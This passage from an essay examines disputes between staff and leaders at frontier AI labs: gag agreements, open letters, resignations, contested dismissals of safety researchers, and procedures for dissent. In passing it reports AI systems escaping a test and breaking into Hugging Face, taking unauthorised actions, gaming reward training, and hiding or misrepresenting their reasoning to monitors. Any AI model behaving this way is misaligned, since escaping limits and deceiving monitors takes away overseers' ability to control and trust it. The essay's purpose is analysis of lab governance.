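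Altman responded within a day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. He may have signed them without reading closely, as executives often do, but the documents make his ignorance harder to excuse. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

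The agreements sometimes backfired. Saunders had planned to leave fairly quietly, to avoid making life harder for colleagues who stayed. He wrote that the agreements destroyed what was left of his trust, and he became a public critic. He also pointed out that the company could dismiss a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then use that person's shares to prevent them from telling the public or the government what had happened.

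On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no financial punishment for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
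- a culture that lets staff discuss risks publicly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in June 2024, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried its signatories weren't yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. OpenAI wasn't the only lab to have used non-disparagement terms. Anthropic acknowledged a month later that some of its own severance agreements had contained them.

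Four current OpenAI employees signed the June 2024 letter, all anonymously. Seven months earlier, more than 750 had openly signed a letter telling the company's directors to resign. Part of the difference is surely that fewer people agreed with the later letter. But the November letter also supported Sam Altman, who was about to return as chief executive, while the June letter criticised the company he ran. If employees will sign the first openly but the second only anonymously, their unity protects a chief executive far more than it protects a safety critic.

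### Did any model become less safe?

OpenAI lost people and a specialised team because of these disputes, which probably also discouraged some criticism. The evidence that they made any particular model more dangerous is much weaker.

One of the three incidents that come up most often happened before GPT-4's public release, when Microsoft tried an early version on users of its Bing search engine in India without the required approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this but confirmed it in 2024. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. The deployment happened before the November crisis, so neither the crisis nor the later resignations can have caused it.

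The facts about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, are less clear. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Musk's lawyer contended that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. Even if it hadn't, nobody has shown that a review would have found a serious danger.

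GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. The company said it had cut no corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. This is the best of the three examples of commercial pressure on safety work, but evidence that the tests were rushed doesn't show that the model was unsafe.

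Some evidence is more favourable to OpenAI. In 2022, Labenz was alarmed to find that the early GPT-4 he was testing would help plan a terrorist attack, and that a version labelled as safe behaved almost the same. He told a board member. He later concluded that OpenAI's safety effort had been much larger than the part he could see, and that releasing GPT-4 when it did was probably for the best. Toner, a critic of Altman, said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). Campbell thought OpenAI's approach was better than that of Musk's company, xAI, though she called this speculative.

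The closure of the Superalignment team is especially hard to connect with 2024 models such as GPT-4o, because the team was studying how to control systems that didn't exist yet. Any harm would come years later, when OpenAI had a much more capable system and lacked a method that the team might have found. By then, OpenAI could also make up for the loss through its other research groups or through new hires, such as the head of preparedness it recruited from Anthropic in February 2026.

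## What have disputes between staff and leaders changed in 2026?

Only 13 people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, and the four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs openly asked for a way to slow AI down, and some of their bosses signed too. In July 2026, shortly before that request, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That incident and similar ones that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later set off most of the year's arguments between staff and leaders.

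### A letter that leaders could sign

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to do AI research. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

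*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), stressed that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown and weren't calling for one yet. By September, 1,386 people had signed, according to a post by Jasmine Wang of OpenAI's safety team that Mowshowitz reprints. Wang guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The share depends heavily on whom she counted, because Google and Meta employ far more people than that, most of whom don't work on frontier models. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it or thought it too weak.

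A thousand employees asked the government to help restrain their industry, but a chief executive signed the same letter, which makes it hard to call a revolt against leadership. The request was narrow enough for people with very different views to support it. Suppose one signatory wants to stop training this week, another thinks the world may need a slowdown in 2028, and a third runs a lab and would slow down only if his rivals had to. All three want the tools for slowing development to exist, but they will disagree as soon as somebody proposes using them. The most popular option in the Chicago scientists' poll of 1945 won votes in much the same way, by leaving open what a "military demonstration" would involve.

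The signatories also asked nothing of their employers. This was reasonable, because one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab. But it meant an executive could sign without giving anything up. The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies shared a worry, but little evidence of whether staff and leaders at any one company agreed on what to do next.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

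Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In posts on X he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

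Coxon's argument was more careful than that phrase suggests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He said that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* notes that he released no documents and alleged no specific wrongdoing. His claim is harder for an outsider to investigate than a claim that a company skipped a test, because it was a judgement about whether the companies were being careful enough, based mostly on what he had seen at work.

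Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly within about a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. The 10 per cent figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His admission about the plan is more informative, because his job requires him to know whether Anthropic has one.

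Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether someone worried about it should keep working at a frontier lab. Their colleagues were not shocked. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which reprints reporting by The New York Times, quotes an Anthropic employee who told a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public" and approved. Although one of its researchers had just denounced it to a hundred million people, Anthropic looks fairly cohesive in these accounts.

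In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit gave more voice to the people who stayed, at least for a while. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Six people told the Times that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and asked those who remained to think about how to use their leverage. By contrast, when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, security officers forbade him to explain why, so his departure persuaded nobody.

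Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, also quit, telling Reuters that nobody could oversee the models at the scale the company was training them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Staff have gained a voice, but each such resignation also leaves one fewer critic inside the company for the next dispute, and the effect of that loss will take longer to appear.

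Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words saying that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman, who had told OpenAI's staff that week that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, quickly agreed, as did Elon Musk. Coxon probably affected the timing of the essay, and certainly the size of its audience, more than he affected what Amodei believed. Amodei had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had repeated its call for the whole industry to pace itself about a week before Coxon resigned.

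### Staff agree across companies, but their leaders don't trust each other

An older quarrel soon complicated the promises to slow down. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a commentary for the Financial Times, Murgia describes the split between OpenAI and Anthropic as deeply personal. At a summit in India in February, the other leaders held hands for a photograph with the prime minister, but Altman and Amodei refused and raised their fists instead. In September both endorsed a slowdown but gave few practical details and insisted they would keep training new generations of models. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to withhold models that lacked adequate safeguards, partly because of pressure from competitors.

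Some employees at both labs wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, but distrust between the two men hindered an agreement, according to Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters. Pachocki had proposed that leading labs be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed one to gain confidence in their safeguards. Other obstacles included both companies' preparations to go public and competitive models from Chinese firms. People familiar with the discussions also told The New York Times that the labs feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed to pause together.

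A researcher at OpenAI who wants to slow down may therefore have more in common with a researcher at Anthropic than with the head of her own company's product division. Such staff are almost a faction across several companies. They can sign the same letters and join the same chats, but only the chief executives can commit their companies to anything, and Altman and Amodei are the two who find it hardest to agree. If enmity makes a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, their personal history could matter a good deal.

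### Robinson's complaint about time

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. On 3 October, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they get worse as models become more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that OpenAI's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted labs to plan slowly and build in layers of protection, as nuclear power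 stations and busy airports do. He also asked them to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and to wait for better science before building much more capable systems.

Robinson could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy building and testing systems that it had very little time for anything so ambitious, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays his explanation from Business Insider. He concluded that the pressure would have to come from outside. Like Boisjoly and his colleagues on the night before Challenger, he seems to have lacked time more than permission to speak.

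OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It had cancelled a major release a few days before the essay appeared. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, which he disclosed, and people explaining why they resigned usually present their employer in a poor light. But he had supervised 12 safety reports, so he was well placed to know whether the people writing them had enough time.

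### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people who worked on safety, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

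All three employees had recently criticised the industry in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a post of 11 September, less than three weeks before Korbak lost his job, in which he said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were discouraging openness at the company and making former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and to keep letting its researchers talk to outside experts. They also wanted clear rules for such contacts.

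OpenAI replied on X the next morning that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also released part of an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Both sides therefore say they want the same policies, but they disagree about why three people lost their jobs. The table draws on Forlini's article, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

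| Disputed question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | The three broke clear policies, more than once | They acted within their mandate and the working norms of the time |
| Was contact with METR the reason? | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says he heard no other reason, and only verbally; Balesni says he was told he spoke too much to outside safety groups |
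| Did Wang misuse access to an executive's email? | No public details | She had the access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and told an executive when she opened a sensitive message by accident |
| Did they leak to the press? | No public details | They deny being the source of an article in The Information about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model |

Outsiders cannot settle these questions without knowing what information the three shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI could agree with that and still object to something he told METR. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

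The fact that all three dismissed employees were critics is weaker evidence that OpenAI targeted them for their criticism than it seems. If one in ten of OpenAI's employees had publicly criticised the company or the industry, the chance that three employees picked at random would all be critics would be one in a thousand. But people who investigate accidents alongside outside auditors handle more sensitive documents than most of their colleagues, and they probably worry more about AI as well. A company that enforced its rules honestly could therefore still dismiss mostly critics.

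Many people are unwilling to give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt because of its history. Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He also recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz accepts, however, that legal or ethical constraints might prevent a company from publishing its reasons even when they are good.

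Like the Oppenheimer decision, the dismissals could discourage dissent whichever account is true. An OpenAI researcher who wants to call METR may decide not to, because she knows that the company dismissed its technical contact with METR but doesn't know what he is supposed to have done wrong.

### Should the next model exist at all?

By late November the argument had moved from the pace of development to whether some models should exist. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to use frontier models only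 inside the labs.

The technical worry is that training by reward teaches capable models to cheat for a higher score, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Researchers used to catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote before acting. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, colleagues who disagree about a model can't settle the matter by running another test, because they may also disagree about whether to believe the result. OpenAI lost Korbak and Balesni, lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, less than two months before Mills's report.

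Several employees told Mills that executives did not grasp how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would choose profit over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even at a cost. It said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

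Anthropic's answer suits its business, which is selling access to its models, but the company is right about the risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it but doesn't stop it from escaping a test. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry their own risks.

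An internal-only policy would also change who can object. Before a release, advisory groups, executives and sometimes directors have to review and approve a model, and once it is out, customers and independent testers begin to find its faults. A lab that never releases its best model might use it for its own research without such a formal review. Keeping a dangerous system from the public, as some staff want, could therefore leave fewer people able to stop its use.

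Two dozen sources can't show how common these views are. Some didn't work for either company, and if Wang's guess about the size of the industry is right, two dozen people are less than 0.2 per cent of its staff. The sources also spoke anonymously, whereas many of September's critics had used their names. Fear after the October dismissals may explain the change, but employees who describe unreleased models to a reporter would have good reason to stay anonymous anyway.

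### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is publicly known about the other large American labs. Google DeepMind's staff joined the discussions after the Hugging Face incident, and its leader, Demis Hassabis, supported the September call for caution.

Meta's leaders seem to disagree about how to pace AI. Zhao, its chief scientist, signed a letter asking for international tools to do so. Seven weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that each lab should set its own pace, because legal liability already gives it a strong reason to prevent harm. The two positions are compatible if Zhao only wants the tools to be available, but they would conflict if a government tried to use them. Zuckerberg has far more power inside Meta than Zhao.

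So many xAI employees announced departures in February that Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) offered to help readers keep track of them. The departures may have been unrelated to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers unusual freedom to argue in public, so their disputes are easier to see than those at the other three labs.

### Which changes did staff cause?

Researchers at frontier labs have more bargaining power than most employees. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that the best are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. That makes it plausible that staff changed company policy in 2026, but the events that alarmed staff also alarmed their bosses. If a model misbehaves in a test, researchers protest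 and the company then pauses, a reporter may credit the protest for a pause that would have happened anyway. The influence of staff is easiest to detect in decisions that no test result could have settled.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Of these disputes, this is the one where staff most likely got their way, because model evaluations have no bearing on a political donation and so can't explain the decision. But the public was also turning against AI, and Brockman may have dropped the plan because such a large gift could have embarrassed the company. It was also an easy concession, since cancelling a donation saves money and delays no product.

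OpenAI's shift on state laws is harder to explain. The company had resisted regulation and opposed pro-regulation candidates. By autumn 2026 it had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi they had helped cause the shift. OpenAI acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the growing capabilities of its technology ultimately drove its positions. Others close to the companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

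The employees have an interest in claiming influence, and the company has an interest in appearing to follow the evidence. The last-minute support in California fits the political explanation best, because a company that expects to lose has little reason to keep fighting. Staff may still have made the change easier by giving executives a respectable reason for it. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests some people in Washington take the researchers' influence seriously, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

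An open letter from Google and OpenAI staff did not stop either company from signing a deal with the Pentagon, though it may have strengthened the safeguards that OpenAI said it had negotiated. In February, Anthropic's leaders refused to let the military use its models for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance, and the administration publicly cut ties with the company. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, staff urged limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories warned that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. OpenAI signed a deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the administration, and Google followed.

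Staff had more effect at Anthropic because they were defending a limit their leaders had already set. The original refusal looks like the leaders' decision, but Curi reports that researchers complicated the company's later attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. An executive who has told his employees that certain uses are unacceptable will find it hard to accept a compromise a few months later, particularly if those employees can easily find work elsewhere.

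The training pauses mostly followed incidents and test results. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The pause followed incidents, which Anthropic had reported in late July, in which its models took unauthorised actions.

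Coxon can't have caused these pauses, because he resigned after the companies had announced them. "Pacing the Frontier" came earlier, but it didn't ask any lab to pause. Staff were certainly worried by then. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the technology company Every, as saying that researchers were concerned because the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought. They had learned this by investigating, so employees like Korbak and Balesni may well have done more to slow their company down by working out what its agents had done than by anything they posted on X.

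OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September also has a technical explanation. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, reportedly said the model did badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The Straits Times adds that it often ignored instructions, which would have annoyed customers as well as safety researchers. No account describes staff threatening to leave if OpenAI released it.

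Pressure from staff may have made OpenAI stricter about what it would tolerate in a test. On 3 September the company released the original Astra, moments after admitting that it was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems. By the end of the month it had held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Between the two decisions, Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. But the successor also seems to have performed worse, so nobody can tell from these two decisions whether OpenAI's standards had changed. It would help to know whether the company would have released GPT-6.1 Astra in June with the same test results. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding it back, because the next day it released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price.

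## Which rules let a lab hear dissent, keep secrets and still decide?

A frontier lab has to keep its model weights and most dangerous findings secret, let its staff report danger, and make decisions that everyone then follows. Rules that help with one of these aims often hinder another. For example, a researcher might discover that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If she describes the method to 2,000 colleagues, one of them may leak it. If she can tell only her manager, he can suppress the finding. And if she can reopen the release decision whenever she thinks of a new argument, the lab may never settle anything, including whether to withdraw a model that is already doing harm.

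Monitoring staff creates a similar conflict. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees. This should make it harder to copy a model's weights unnoticed. But an employee gathering test results to support a complaint may look like one preparing to steal them. The same policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, but this protects them less if the company can see who opened the files. A lab could better preserve both security and anonymity by forbidding leak investigators from identifying anyone who used the reporting channel.

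Labs must also choose how many people may read a sensitive document. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show its full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and gives the rest a version with minimal cuts. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, and each reader has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking a report and a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular mistake in it. If everyone reads it, somebody will almost certainly spot the mistake, but the chance of a leak is 98 per cent. With 200 readers, the chance of a leak falls to 33 per cent, and the chance of spotting the mistake is still 87 per cent.

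The change looks sensible on those numbers, but the calculation assumes that the 200 readers think independently. Anthropic's policy sets a minimum number of readers but doesn't specify how to choose them. If most came from the teams that wrote the report, they would tend to miss the same mistakes the writers did.

### Who decides and who hears an objection

The table compares the published rules of three labs. Some of OpenAI's entries may change when it finishes revising its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

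| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | A corporate governance body |
| Who advises? | Internal experts, other staff and sometimes outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts when asked | Safety staff, who prepare the case for release |
| Who can halt a release? | Either of the two deciders; the board and the Trust when the case depends on what rivals are doing | Leadership, or the board's safety committee | The governance body, by rejecting the safety case |
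| Does anyone record dissent? | Internal feedback goes to the board and the Trust | The advisory group's advice and reasoning, but no published rule for an individual's dissent | No published rule |
| Where does a report of a breach go? | To the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive, anonymously if the employee wishes | Through the company's policy on raising concerns, which includes a hotline | Through Google's general reporting channels |
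| Who hears an appeal? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed on dissent. Before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report, they receive comments from staff on its weaknesses. They must then pass those comments to the board and the Trust along with their decision. On the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers' objections never got past middle management. A rule like this would have sent them higher. But directors normally receive the comments after the executives have decided. A director who finds an objection persuasive may have to ask the executives to reverse a decision that staff are already carrying out, which is harder than asking for a delay.

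The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it. These jobs can conflict. An employee who thinks the officer misread the policy can go to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least one director must be available to receive complaints about the officer's conduct. The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, so directors see the complaints that investigators rejected. But the employee who complained has no right to put her case to the directors or to hear why they agreed with the investigators.

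A channel for reporting breaches is also little help to someone who thinks a decision was dangerous even though it followed every rule. When Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, he wasn't reporting a breach, because the policy doesn't require the company to have such a plan. Most of the serious disputes of 2026 were of this kind. Staff can raise such concerns as comments on a Risk Report, but those reports come out only every three to six months.

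OpenAI's rules give individual employees a smaller role. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists staff as one of several sources of incident reports. The legal department oversees changes to the framework, and those who can propose them include the Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers and the executives. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is too weak would have to persuade one of them to propose a change. This keeps the rules stable, but employees who notice a problem may have to convince others who haven't seen it directly.

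OpenAI has since extended its checks to models that it hasn't released. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This partly addresses the worry that a lab could use a dangerous model internally with nobody in a position to object. But OpenAI wrote only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the company could follow the process without consulting the group every time.

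At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds can go on general release only after a governance body accepts a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as SUBSAFE does. But the people who write a safety case want it accepted, and Google publishes no rule requiring them to include the views of colleagues who disagree. A body that reads only the case could therefore approve it without knowing anyone had objected.

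### How much is a written promise worth?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies handle risk, assessed twelve developers' safety frameworks in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

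The gap between companies' promises and the best promises their rivals had already made was largest in governance. The median score was 20 per cent, but a company that adopted the best promises would have scored 75 per cent. Most frameworks didn't make clear who made the final decision or who had a veto. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. These gaps are easier to close than the technical ones, since a company can appoint a risk officer without new research.

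Risk culture was one of six parts of the governance assessment, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, so a company could gain marks for culture by describing a good one. They acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice and that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. Two labs that each promise to protect people who speak up would earn the same mark, even if a tester who delays a launch gets thanked at the next staff meeting in one lab and gets a dull new assignment in the other.

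The same researchers also designed the standard behind the scores, and someone who doubts that AI should copy nuclear power's methods could reasonably give the percentages less weight. The comparison between companies is more useful than the absolute numbers, but it is becoming outdated because Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has added a second framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI, published ratings of eight companies in the same month. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or worse. It assessed the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies, among other things, and how companies had treated people who used them, which comes closer to measuring whether staff can speak up. But the record of that treatment consists mostly of public disputes, so the rating can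 miss both quiet punishments and complaints that managers handled well. Both ratings came before OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

Written promises can still matter because they give employees a rule to cite. A tester who got four days can report a breach if the framework requires two weeks of testing before release, but if it requires testing "as appropriate", she can only report that she disagrees with her manager. California can now fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, which makes the promises more credible but also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

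Companies can avoid some of that risk by writing two documents, one for legal compliance and one for voluntary commitments. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for starting this practice with a weaker compliance framework that doesn't bind its internal use of its models. There is a fair case for the split, since a company might drop an ambitious promise if it could be fined for failing to keep it. But an employee who reports a breach of the voluntary document may find that it has no legal force.

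### One objection at a nuclear regulator

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power stations, an employee who disagrees with an agency decision or practice can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three, including one person chosen from names the employee suggests, studies the objection and writes a report. The senior manager responsible then decides and explains the decision in writing. The employee can appeal, usually to the agency's highest career official, and can ask for the file to be made public. None of the three labs has published a similar procedure.

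Michael Peck used this procedure in July 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. New research by the plant's owner suggested that three nearby faults could shake the ground harder than the plant's original safety analysis had allowed for. Peck thought the licence required the owner to prove that essential equipment would survive such an earthquake, and he thought the reactors should shut down until the owner had proved it. In 2012 he had refused to endorse an agency document on the subject, under a separate procedure that attaches a dissenter's reasons to the document.

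The panel disagreed with Peck, concluding that engineers had already checked the plant against a stronger earthquake on another fault, so the new findings did not make the plant unsafe. The responsible manager accepted that conclusion in 2014, and Peck appealed. While the appeal was pending, the Associated Press obtained his objection and published a story about it. The plant kept running throughout the process, which ended in September, about 14 months after Peck filed his objection. The executive director for operations rejected the appeal, and the NRC released the documents.

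Peck lost, but he got three things that the dissenters in earlier cases did not: people who hadn't made the original decision examined his argument, a named official had to answer it, and outsiders could eventually judge both sides. When Szilard petitioned Truman, officials filed the petition away. The NRC could still decide, because Peck's objection had to be heard but didn't give him a veto.

The procedure can also contain dissent without the agency learning from it. Senior officials hear appeals against their own subordinates' decisions, and they may find it easier to defend the agency than to admit that it was wrong for years. Making part of the record public helps guard against this, but an AI lab could publish much less, since its file might describe how to make a weapon or get round a safeguard.

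Staff confidence in the procedure is mixed at best. An internal NRC study in 2018 found that some employees who had formally disagreed believed it had led to setbacks such as poor appraisals or lost promotions, and that fear of this discouraged others. People whose objections failed may blame the objection for a setback that had another cause. But an employee deciding whether to file will consider what happened to her colleagues, and she can't tell what caused their setbacks either. In 2016, seven NRC engineers who were worried about an electrical fault at nuclear plants petitioned their own agency as private citizens, through a procedure meant for the public.

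An AI lab would have to answer much faster. OpenAI released Astra and shelved its successor in the same month, so an answer after 14 months would concern a model that few people still used. A lab could copy the written answer and the independent panel but set a limit of perhaps ten working days. If two teams signed the objection, it could also hold the release until the answer was due. In the ten-team lab, letting any one team stop a release blocked about 40 per cent of safe models. Requiring a second signature would reduce that to about 9 per cent, and the hold would delay those models by ten working days at most.

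The second-signature rule would work worst for the most sensitive findings, because a team with secret knowledge may not be allowed to show another team why it is worried. To prevent this, the lab would need a few people in each part of the company with clearance to read such evidence and sign based on it.

### What the law protects

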